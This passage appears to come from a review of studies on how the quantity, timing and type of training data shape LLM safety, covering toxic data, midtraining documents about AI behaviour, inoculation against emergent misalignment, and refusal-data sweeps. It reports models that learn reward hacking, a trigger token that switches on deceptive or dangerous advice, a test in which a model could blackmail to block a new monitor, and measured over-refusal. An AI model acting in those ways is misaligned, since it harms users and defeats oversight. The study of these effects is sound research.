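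Li and colleagues tested the link between rarity and entanglement in a tiny transformer with four internal dimensions. Three artificial sources each produced four distinct sequences, making 12 features. No arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions can keep every feature's entanglement below about 0.43. The well-represented features averaged about 0.8. Features from a source with little data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply towards that average as the researchers added data from that source. They trained the model ten times on each dataset.

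The evidence from the language models is less direct. Probes detected toxicity more accurately in the 25% model than in the clean one, by an average of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and probes on more of the heads were very accurate. But probe accuracy does not measure entanglement, because a concept can be easy to detect and still overlap with others.

The steering results fit the mechanism only partly. If toxicity is less entangled in the 10% model, the same steering should do less damage there. Instead, medium steering raised that model's loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28. This comparison may be unfair, because a given strength may produce a larger shift in one model than in the other. The results at matched loss support the mechanism better than those at matched strength.

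The mechanism explains the improvement up to 10% toxic data better than it explains the decline after that. In the tiny transformer, entanglement fell and then levelled off without rising again. In the language models, probes on the 25% model were still more accurate than probes on the clean model, even though 25% is well past the turning point. Li and colleagues suggest that too much toxic data can make toxicity harder to steer, but they do not establish why.

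A decline could also occur without any loss of steerability. Weak steering left the clean model with 88% of its original ToxiGen toxicity and the 10% model with 33%. If that fraction stayed at 33% for all larger shares while unsteered toxicity kept rising, steered toxicity would rise too. A model with an unsteered score of 60, for example, would have a steered score of about 20. On this account, the turning point is where the benefit of a clearer concept stops growing while the tendency to write toxic text continues to increase. Measuring entanglement at every share would help decide between the two explanations.

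### Safety data introduced at different times

Models can also learn about harmful topics from text that puts those topics in context. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined four steps: a classifier that identifies unsafe web pages, rewritten versions of those pages, synthetic examples of refusals with moral reasoning, and a special token that marks unsafe content and lets developers steer the finished model away from generating it. Attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this combined result does not isolate the effect of any single kind of data.

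Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data to study timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data from the start, after 20% of training, or after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on text the classifier had judged safe. A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained only on such text throughout, as it would if a developer filtered out all unsafe content.

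They tested the models with ordinary sampling and with a search method called SafeBeam. SafeBeam generates ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half for which the model gives the unsafe-content token the highest probability.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
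| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under the GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. Like the 4chan results, this suggests that a model needs some exposure to harmful topics to handle them well. But here the exposure came largely from rewritten pages, so the result doesn't show that raw abusive text is necessary. A direct comparison would add equal amounts of raw and rewritten harmful text to separate copies of the same clean data.

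The results also show that distinguishing clearly between safe and unsafe text internally does not guarantee that a model will behave safely. Probes separated the two kinds of text best in the models that received safety data earliest. Those models were the safest in most tests with SafeBeam, but with ordinary sampling, models that started receiving safety data later were usually safer.

This experiment varied the start time and quantity of safety data together. The model that received safety data from the start trained on the modified mixture for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for the model that started after 20% of training, 240 billion for the one that started after 60%, and none for the safe-only model. The results can therefore also be read as showing that safety peaks at an intermediate quantity. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that timing must matter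 beyond quantity, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. This follows only if quantity alone has a monotonic effect, which is in doubt. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same amount of safety data and vary only the timing.

It is also hard to locate a turning point with only the four start times. The reported spread for ordinary sampling appears to come from generating answers five times with each model, so it would not include differences between pretraining runs.

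Introducing safety data early may also affect helpfulness, but findings differ across studies. Sam and colleagues found that earlier starts slightly increased compliance with harmless requests under ordinary sampling but led to slightly more refusals under SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues reported no loss of performance on general tasks. However, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports severe over-refusal, noticeably lower helpfulness, and a substantial drop in instruction following in SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*.

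### Order and quantity varied separately

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) held the amount of bad data fixed and changed its order. They trained four-layer transformers on an artificial language of short personal profiles, subject to five rules. One rule required anyone named Alice to work as a builder. "Misaligned" sentences broke a rule but were otherwise grammatical.

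The researchers trained 20 models on 40% misaligned sentences throughout pretraining. They trained another 20 on a share that rose from 5% to 80%, so both groups saw the same total amount of misaligned text. All the models then trained only on rule-following sentences. Afterwards, both groups almost never broke a rule when writing freely, but when a prompt specifically triggered a rule, the models trained on the rising share were less likely to break it.

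Models trained on a schedule that fell from 80% to 5% misaligned sentences broke fewer rules before fine-tuning than models trained on the rising schedule. After fine-tuning, they did as badly as models trained on 80% throughout, while models trained on the rising schedule did as well as those trained on a constant 5%. Later training on cleaner data therefore did not repair the damage from early exposure to bad data.

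These results support the idea that timing can matter on its own, and that clean data should come first. They don't support adding bad data, because among the constant schedules 5% gave much better results than 80%, and there was no 0% schedule to test whether a little bad data is better than none. The models were also tiny, and breaking a rule about someone's job is very different from writing abuse.

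In another experiment, Bruijns and colleagues trained two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, then fine-tuned them to refuse one of these tasks. Models trained mostly on one task at first, then on a gradually more even mixture, rarely refused the wrong task. Models trained on an even mixture throughout made this mistake much more often, at least early in fine-tuning. The comparison included only models that had learned both tasks well, which were all 100 trained on the changing mixture and 22 of the 100 trained on the even one.

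The internal representations differed in the same way. The directions for the two tasks were almost at right angles with the changing mixture, but nearly identical at the start of fine-tuning with the even mixture. This supports the claim that separate representations make selective safety training easier. It also complicates the account of where separation comes from, because a larger share of the data does not always give a concept a more distinct direction. In the toy experiment of Li and colleagues, features became less entangled as their source's data grew towards parity with the others. Here, constant parity produced the most overlap, and even a constant 15:85 mixture reduced wrongful refusals.

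*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) held the timing fixed and varied the quantity. It ended pretraining with 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, then applied the same SFT and DPO. The scores measure how much safety the later training eroded, so lower is better. Safety text reduced erosion from 51.2 to 35.7 on the harmful prompts in XSTest and from 11.8 to 7.2 on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

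The safety collection contained 219 million tokens, so the full run repeated it about 2.3 times. A single pass gave scores of 35.3 and 7.9, close to the full effect. The effect appears to saturate, although three amounts of data are too few to rule out a turning point.

### Unsafe images in training data

The clearest opposing evidence comes from image-generation models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. They tested it on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images. They used a fixed subset of 4,000 prompts for some comparisons, including the only test of a 0.6% share.

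| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, subset | Unsafe output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 15.6% | 25.3% |
| 0.6% | Not tested | 18.4% | Not tested |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | Not tested | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 25.4% | 32.2% |

Unsafe output rose steadily with the unsafe share of the training data, then began to level off. A second set of training runs, with unsafe shares of 0%, 1.2% and 9.6%, gave almost the same final rates. The whole increase came from adversarial prompts, since every model produced unsafe pictures for only about 1% of safe prompts. The hate and self-harm categories did not follow the overall rise, but neither correlated significantly with the unsafe share, so they are weak evidence of a turning point.

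The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million images instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Doubling the length of training at a 0.6% share barely changed the rate. In the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number of documents mattered more than their share. Every main run had 100,000 training steps, so the unsafe images replaced safe ones, as in a replacement sweep.

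Removing unsafe images from the training data did not eliminate unsafe outputs. When the researchers kept only images that four separate classifiers judged safe, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. The rate was 23.1% when they trained on filtered real photographs instead of synthetic pictures. They suggest that a model can combine elements of individually safe images into an unsafe one.

The steady rise is consistent with the 4chan experiment, where toxicity also rose with 4chan's share before any intervention. The dispute is about the effect of later training. Fine-tuning the image models on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures raised unsafe output at every contamination level, and the cleanest model remained the safest. But that fine-tuning was meant to improve the pictures' appearance, so it does not test whether contamination makes safety training more effective.

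Replacing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image model, provides a closer test. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the standard encoder with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to remove unsafe concepts. Unsafe output fell to 9.6% for the model trained on no unsafe images and to 13.0% for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images. The clean model was still safer, and SafeCLIP helped both models about equally. However, unlike steering or DPO, SafeCLIP does not act on what the image generator has learned, so a better internal concept of unsafe content would have had little chance to help.

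## Midtraining experiments that vary documents about AI behaviour

The experiments above varied how much harmful material a model trained on. Developers can also vary the documents about AI systems that a model trains on. They use existing language models to write many synthetic documents, such as news articles, chat logs and laboratory notes, that show AI assistants acting in a certain way and explain why. The new model trains on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction, usually in midtraining, so it has learned from them before post-training begins.

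### How documents can shape later learning

Post-training examples are often ambiguous because several motives would produce the same answers. Documents from earlier in training can make the model more likely to adopt one of those motives. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simple invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter based on fairness, and others on documents about clerks who keep costs as low as possible. All the models then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the crew chosen under the charter was always also the cheapest.

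When the charter and cost conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter followed the charter in 90% of cases. The same model trained on documents about costs chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

The same approach might limit the damage from bad fine-tuning data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, can cause broadly harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Inoculation ties the bad behaviour to a stated context so that it does not appear elsewhere. Developers normally state that context in the fine-tuning prompts, but *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests whether midtraining can establish it first.

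The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia. The token had no earlier associations, so the training documents could define it as the name of a special training mode in which AI assistants misbehave for research purposes. The documents showed assistants in this mode giving risky advice, deceiving people or helping malicious users, with commentary explaining that they behave normally outside it. In one, an assistant tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher's note in the document adds that the assistant would have recommended emergency care outside the mode.

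The main experiment had four steps:

1. Midtraining on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of "replay", text that the base model had already seen in pretraining.
2. SFT on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the new token.
3. Fine-tuning on 18,447 conversations containing risky financial, medical or sports advice, each with an opening instruction that placed the model in the special mode.
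4. Testing with an opening instruction that did not contain the token.

A comparison model trained without the documents gave misaligned answers to 49% of new questions similar to the risky-advice data, and averaged 41% across six other tests on topics such as the model's goals, deception and forbidden requests. With the documents, the rates were 21% and 17%. The same opening instructions did not help without the documents, so the wording of the instructions cannot explain the improvement. Harmless habits in the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, still carried over to ordinary use. Standard inoculation prompting did better on questions similar to the training data and about equally well on the other tests.

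### The sweep from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues then trained nine versions of the 120-billion-parameter model on different amounts of these documents.

| Inoculation documents | Misaligned, questions like the training data | Misaligned, other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| 300 million tokens, main model | 21% | 17% |
| 300 million tokens, new run for the sweep | 26% | 19% |
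| 1.8 billion tokens | 38% | 26% |

Ten million tokens of documents had little effect, but every amount from 100 million upwards kept misalignment well below the level without documents. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, both on questions similar to the training data and on average across the other tests. Beyond that, it rose on the similar questions, while the average on the other tests stayed about the same up to 750 million tokens and then rose. At 1.8 billion tokens, misalignment was still 11 percentage points below the level without documents on the similar questions, compared with 23 points at 300 million, and 15 points below on the other tests, compared with 22.

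The published error bars reflect variation between five versions of the fine-tuning data, such as one in German and one in verse, but not variation between midtraining runs, because each size had only one. The two 300-million-token models, trained on different draws of documents, give a rough idea of how much runs vary. Their rates differed by five points on the first measure and two on the second. The later rises of 12 and 7 points are clearly larger, which favours a real turning point, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence of how much runs vary.

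In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the last fine-tuning step with reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice, and tested four amounts of documents. A retrained 300-million-token model was far less resistant to misalignment than the main model, even though both had the same amount of data. They concluded that chance partly determines whether a midtraining run gives protection that survives reinforcement learning.

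The sweep varies the amount of data, but it is unclear how this changes the mixture proportion. The main model trained on equal parts documents and replay, but O'Brien and colleagues say this recipe does not apply to the sweep, and their description of the sweep does not give a replay amount. If replay stayed at 300 million tokens, this was an addition sweep in which the documents' share increased from 3% to 86%. In that case, the later rise could mean that the model needed more ordinary text alongside the documents.

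If replay instead grew in step with the documents, the documents' share stayed at 50% and only the length of training changed. Drawing 1.8 billion tokens of replay text from the main experiment's collection of about 128 million would also have repeated that collection about 14 times. Either the extra training or the repetition could then have caused the rise. A run with 300 million tokens of documents and much more varied ordinary text would help separate these possibilities.

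### Neglected negation as a possible cause

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which they did not test. Every document contains an example of misbehaviour and a condition that limits the misbehaviour to the special mode. Mayne and colleagues found in *Negation Neglect* (2026) that models struggle to learn negated and conditional statements from pretraining-style text. Past 300 million tokens, the examples may therefore influence the model more than the condition does.

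Some other results fit this explanation. After reinforcement learning, models often still gave harmful answers when the instruction stated that they were not in the special mode. They seem to have responded more to the token's presence than to the meaning of the sentence. Baines and colleagues used documents that described only the conduct the model was supposed to learn, and the instructions for writing them never called for naming and rejecting the alternative. Increasing the amount of these documents, up to a billion tokens, produced no general reversal. But the task, models and measure were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

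Training on 300 million tokens about misbehaviour did not by itself make the main model misbehave, which limits how far the explanation can go. Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0% of questions like the training data and 2% on the other tests. Measuring the 1.8-billion-token model in the same way would be a simple test. If that model had learned the misbehaviour without the condition, it might already give harmful answers before the fine-tuning. If it did not give such answers, the extra documents must have affected how it learned from the risky advice.

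The examples of misbehaviour also help the documents work. At 300 million tokens, documents that quoted an assistant's harmful answers protected the model better than documents that only described the special mode. Similarly, when Baines and colleagues replaced their charter's worked examples of two rules with general descriptions, models followed those rules less often. If examples help at first but later cause the rise, then in a sweep using description-only documents the rise should start later or not occur.

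Declining variety is another possibility. The main collection paired 500 behaviours per topic with 100 types of document and drew four documents from each pair. If the larger collection used the same lists, it would have needed about 20 documents per pair, and the later ones may have added little new. Nobody appears to have tested this either.

### Failure to carry over to other model sizes

O'Brien and colleagues tuned the amount and type of documents for the 120-billion-parameter model, and those settings did not work reliably on the 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter Nemotron models. At 30 billion, the documents were not consistently effective. At 550 billion, they substantially reduced misalignment on the other tests but made no notable difference on questions similar to the training data. Size alone does not explain this pattern, since the middle-sized model did best. The best settings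 for the other two models may be different. The team ran the full sweep at only one size, so they could not tell whether the turning point moves with model size or disappears.

The content of the documents also mattered less in the largest model. In control documents, the special mode had nothing to do with misbehaviour. In one set, an AI in the mode related every question to baking. At 120 billion parameters, the controls reduced misalignment by an average of 9 points on questions like the training data and 13 on the other tests, compared with about 32 and 20 for documents about misbehaviour. At 550 billion, the two kinds of document performed about equally well. Some of the protection may therefore come from learning that a special mode exists, regardless of what happens in it. If so, a turning point could depend on more than the number of tokens about misbehaviour.

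### Other comparisons of amount

Two other studies varied the amount of text about AI behaviour, but neither produced a curve as detailed as the nine-point sweep. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without such documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) diluted its documents with different amounts of ordinary text.

| Study | Amounts compared | Response |
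|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nine amounts, 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens | Turning, with the best result at 300 million |
| Baines and colleagues | 1 million to 1 billion tokens, always mixed equally with replay | Generally steady but weak improvement |
| Tice and colleagues, share of training text | None or about 1% | Unmeasured beyond these two points |
| Tice and colleagues, stage of training | About 500 million tokens late, or 5.5 billion throughout | Possibly saturating, but timing also changed |
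| Jose and Stastny | 1%, 10% and 50% of documents | Slightly less misalignment at the highest share, measured before reinforcement learning |

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The base model, trained without synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered this to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving ones raised it to 51%. The documents about well-behaved systems also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions whose scenarios they did not cover. Tice and colleagues tested only one share of each kind of document, so their results cannot show whether 0.1% would have been enough or 5% would have been too much.

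Post-training changed the ranking. After the same SFT and DPO, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues compare this to the 4chan results, in which harmful text made later correction more effective. Documents about good behaviour still gave the best results. When the researchers added the documents about misbehaviour only near the end of base training, the harm persisted through post-training.

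Adding the good documents late was nearly as effective as including them throughout. After post-training, the misaligned-choice rate was 13.2% with about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents spread across base training and 15.2% with 500 million tokens at the very end. The difference of only two percentage points, despite eleven times as much text, could reflect saturation. However, late documents may also have more influence per token, since they produced the larger changes in the base models. Fiction featuring friendly AI characters worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, even though the fiction collection contained about 880 million tokens. The amount that works for one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to the right amount for another.

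Jose and Stastny used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, so this was not midtraining in the usual sense. They trained it on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as acceptable and useful to developers. They then taught the model to reward hack through reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests. The documents made the model speak well of reward hacking but did not stop misalignment from spreading. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward-hacking models that had not been trained on the documents.

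The synthetic documents had raised misalignment even before reinforcement learning, and Jose and Stastny ran the dilution test to see whether too high a concentration was responsible. They trained on mixtures with 50%, 90% and 99% ordinary text, which contained about 56,000, 11,000 and 1,500 synthetic documents. The first two mixtures had about 113,000 documents in total, and the third had about 150,000. Misalignment rose slightly with dilution, and every mixture scored worse than the original model.

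Nearly all of that increase came from one test, in which the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. With the 50% mixture, the score on this test rose from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to an average of ten scores. The dilution test is close to a replacement sweep, but it measures an unwanted side effect of the documents. It does not show how the amount of these documents affects inoculation, because the researchers did not report reinforcement learning on the more diluted models.

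A separate experiment suggests why the documents failed to inoculate. Models were trained on about 59 million tokens linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. Those that then learned to hack during reinforcement learning gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad character. The new token in the Nemotron experiments fits this explanation because it had no existing associations to override.

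Baines and colleagues ran the broadest test of document quantity outside the nine-point sweep. Training on 1 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens had no effect on their smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters. In larger models, more documents generally strengthened the intended motive, but only weakly. They could have missed a small reversal because they ran most conditions only once and went up to a billion tokens only with the charter documents.

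The later fine-tuning data mattered much more than the number of documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with examples that favoured low cost over the charter, the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. It still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about an AI's principles helped in several settings, but helped less when models faced pressure or conflict after SFT. Their summary gives no amounts or dose curve, so it does not show how the benefits varied with the amount of these documents.

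## Fine-tuning experiments that vary refusal examples

The effects of fine-tuning can outweigh those of midtraining. Developers also usually teach a model to refuse during fine-tuning, by training it on harmful requests paired with safe answers. In most experiments that vary the number of these examples, harmful compliance steadily falls and over-refusal steadily rises as examples are added. In a few, harmful compliance rises as examples are added.

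### The early pattern

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA and other open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially less harmful without much loss of general ability. With the largest numbers of safety examples, the models also refused safe requests that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

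Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta had found something similar at a larger scale with *Llama 2* (2023). They kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and added up to 0.1 million safety examples. Safety scores improved as they added more, and average helpfulness stayed the same. Over-refusal rose from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless. It rose only from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts, so the measured increase depended heavily on the test prompts.

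The right proportion of safety data also depends on model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) reported that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. The larger model was better at telling adversarial requests from borderline ones, so it could refuse more adversarial requests without refusing as many borderline ones. A proportion tuned on a small model may therefore be too high for a large one.

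In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured the early part of the curve more finely. They added random examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety set to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture. The harm score in the table runs from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe).

| Safety examples added | Share of data | Harm score | Attack success rate |
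|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | About 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The first 250 examples lowered attack success by about 44 percentage points, and the next 750 lowered it by only 7 more. Harmful compliance levelled off without rising again, so the argument for stopping early is that over-refusal kept increasing.

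These results are averages over ten random draws. Some of the other selection methods that Pham and colleagues tried had only one run per amount, and their curves are less smooth. With one method, attack success was 13.1% at 250 examples, 15.2% at 350 and 8.4% at 500. The two-point rise between the first two amounts is weak evidence that extra safety data had begun to do harm, because it compares single runs, and even the ten-run averages have margins of 1.4 to 2.1 points at those amounts.

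### Diluting refusals with general data

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the safety data fixed at 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and added between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. As the general data grew, the models lost less of their general ability but gained less safety. Whichever general dataset produced the larger safety gain also produced the larger loss of ability.

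They then compared safety data alone with a mixture that included 12,000 general examples. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, followed by the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10.

| Model | Before training | Safety data only | With general data | Safety data only, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1%, 7.65 | 0.1%, 6.64 | 16.3%, 6.80 | 7.8%, 7.64 |
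| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3%, 7.43 | 0.1%, 6.06 | 15.3%, 7.10 | 0.5%, 7.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7%, 6.55 | 0.0%, 3.08 | 29.4%, 5.83 | 7.2%, 6.20 |

For all three models, adding general data restored some conversational ability but reduced resistance to jailbreaks somewhat. The last column shows results for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA on safety data alone gave lower attack success and better conversation scores than full-parameter training on the mixture. A sweep over proportions with full-parameter training could therefore identify a compromise between safety and conversational ability that changing the training method would make unnecessary.

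Diluting safety data with general helpfulness data can cancel the safety gain on some tests. When Mou and colleagues trained the Llama model with DPO on safety pairs alone, WildJailbreak attack success fell from 18.3% to 6.5%. When they mixed in general helpfulness pairs, attack success was 21.2%, slightly above the starting point. On the other two safety benchmarks, it remained below its starting level.

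A mixture can still improve both safety and general answers relative to the original model. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six languages with about 15% safety data. SFT followed by DPO reduced harmful answers by 54.7%, and judges preferred the new model's general answers to the original's 71% of the time. The study also included a dataset with no safety data and one with only safety data. These had about 60,000 and 5,500 examples, while the 15% mixture had about 35,000, so a comparison could not separate the effect of the safety share from that of the amount of training.

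Later training on general data can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, researchers trained base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more harmless instructions. One version paired the harmful requests with stock refusals, and another paired them with answers that discussed why each request was harmful.

| Model | Stock refusals: before, after | Specific answers: before, after |
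|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3%, 74.8% | 28.8%, 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9%, 86.5% | 10.5%, 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9%, 79.8% | 35.1%, 60.6% |

The figures are rates of harmful answers before and after the additional harmless training. Every model was safer at both points with specific answers, although the safety share was 10% in both versions. The additional training still greatly eroded safety, raising Mistral's rate of harmful answers by about 60 percentage points in both versions. A safety share chosen from results measured immediately after safety training may therefore be too low for a model that other developers will fine-tune again.

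### Adding harmless requests that look dangerous

Ordinary instructions do little to teach a model the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so some developers add borderline examples, which pair harmless but dangerous-sounding requests with helpful answers. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* describes a sweep over both kinds of data, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions but given no safety training.

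The researchers first trained on safety examples alone. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 0.70% with 1,800, and nearly all of that drop had occurred by 1,200. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They then combined three amounts of safety data with five amounts of borderline data. Each cell in the table below gives the unsafe rate on 2,000 harmful prompts, then over-refusal on 500 harmless ones.

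| Borderline examples | 1,000 safety examples | 1,200 safety examples | 1,400 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00%, 13.0% | 0.85%, 12.0% | 0.80%, 12.2% |
| 600 | 1.90%, 3.2% | 1.45%, 4.0% | 1.15%, 5.0% |
| 800 | 1.95%, 2.0% | 1.45%, 2.8% | 1.10%, 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.55%, 2.2% | 1.10%, 2.8% | 1.10%, 4.2% |
| 1,200 | 1.60%, 1.2% | 1.10%, 1.4% | 1.10%, 2.0% |
| 1,400 | 1.50%, 1.0% | 1.20%, 1.8% | 1.05%, 1.6% |

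The first 600 borderline examples cut over-refusal by more than half in every column and raised the unsafe rate. Adding more seems to have lowered it. Across the three columns, the models gave 53 unsafe answers with no borderline examples, 90 with 600 and 75 with 1,400. The initial rise is fairly clear, but the later fall of 15 answers out of 6,000 could easily be chance.

For three mixtures in the grid, no other mixture did better on both measures: 1,200 safety examples with 1,200 borderline ones (22 unsafe answers and 7 unnecessary refusals), 1,000 with 1,400 (30 and 5), and 1,400 with 1,400 (21 and 8). These differences are too small to establish a best ratio.

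The over-refusal rates are also lower than they would be on unfamiliar prompts, because the researchers made the validation prompts the same way as the borderline training examples. The model trained on 1,200 of each refused about 28% of harmless requests on five separate benchmarks, compared with 1.4% on the validation prompts. The researchers used those five benchmarks and four safety benchmarks to compare three datasets of equal size.

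| 2,400 training examples | Average unsafe rate | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half safety, half borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Safety only | 2.1% | 56.5% |

In this small replacement sweep, both measures change monotonically. The first 1,200 safety examples reduced unsafe answers by 23 points and raised over-refusal by about 10 points. The next 1,200 reduced unsafe answers by about 2 more points and raised over-refusal by another 29.

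More data need not worsen the trade-off if it includes both kinds. The researchers also trained on WildJailbreak's training set, which includes harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Using 262,000 examples from it instead of 2,400 lowered the Llama model's unsafe rate from 17.7% to 10.8% and its over-refusal from 36.8% to 28.5%. The number of safety-related examples is therefore a poor guide to over-refusal unless one also knows how many call for a helpful answer.

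*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* tests how the difficulty of the harmful prompts affects the same trade-off. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the model they would train and counted how many were harmful. They trained on either the half of the prompts with the highest counts or a random half, with or without an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table shows attack success, then refusals of harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

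| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5%, 22.4% | 20.1%, 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1%, 83.8% | 1.1%, 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1%, 78.6% | 0.9%, 91.4% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1%, 49.0% | 3.4%, 66.2% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9%, 30.0% | 6.8%, 52.4% |

When the mixture included lookalikes, training on harder prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The difficulty of the prompts can therefore change the balance between unsafe answers and over-refusal even when the number of examples stays the same. The one-to-one ratio also left more over-refusal in the smaller model, which fits Grattafiori and colleagues' observation that smaller models are worse at telling adversarial requests from borderline ones. The researchers tested only one ratio, so they could not have detected a turning point.

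### When more safety data raise harmful compliance

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that some safety data made models comply with more harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, drawn from one of two public collections, BeaverTails or Aegis. For the mathematics dataset GSM8K, that meant about 72 safety examples.

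The table averages attack success over all seven tasks. The rows between the two random-sample rows come from attempts to repair the BeaverTails data or select examples from it.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With BeaverTails refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
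| With BeaverTails answers rewritten by the model | 21.5% | 35.4% | 82.2% |
| With BeaverTails refusals chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With the longest Aegis answers | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |

Adding 1% of random BeaverTails examples nearly tripled the success rate of attacks on the Llama model, while adding the same amount of Aegis data cut it by more than half. The proportion of safety data was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

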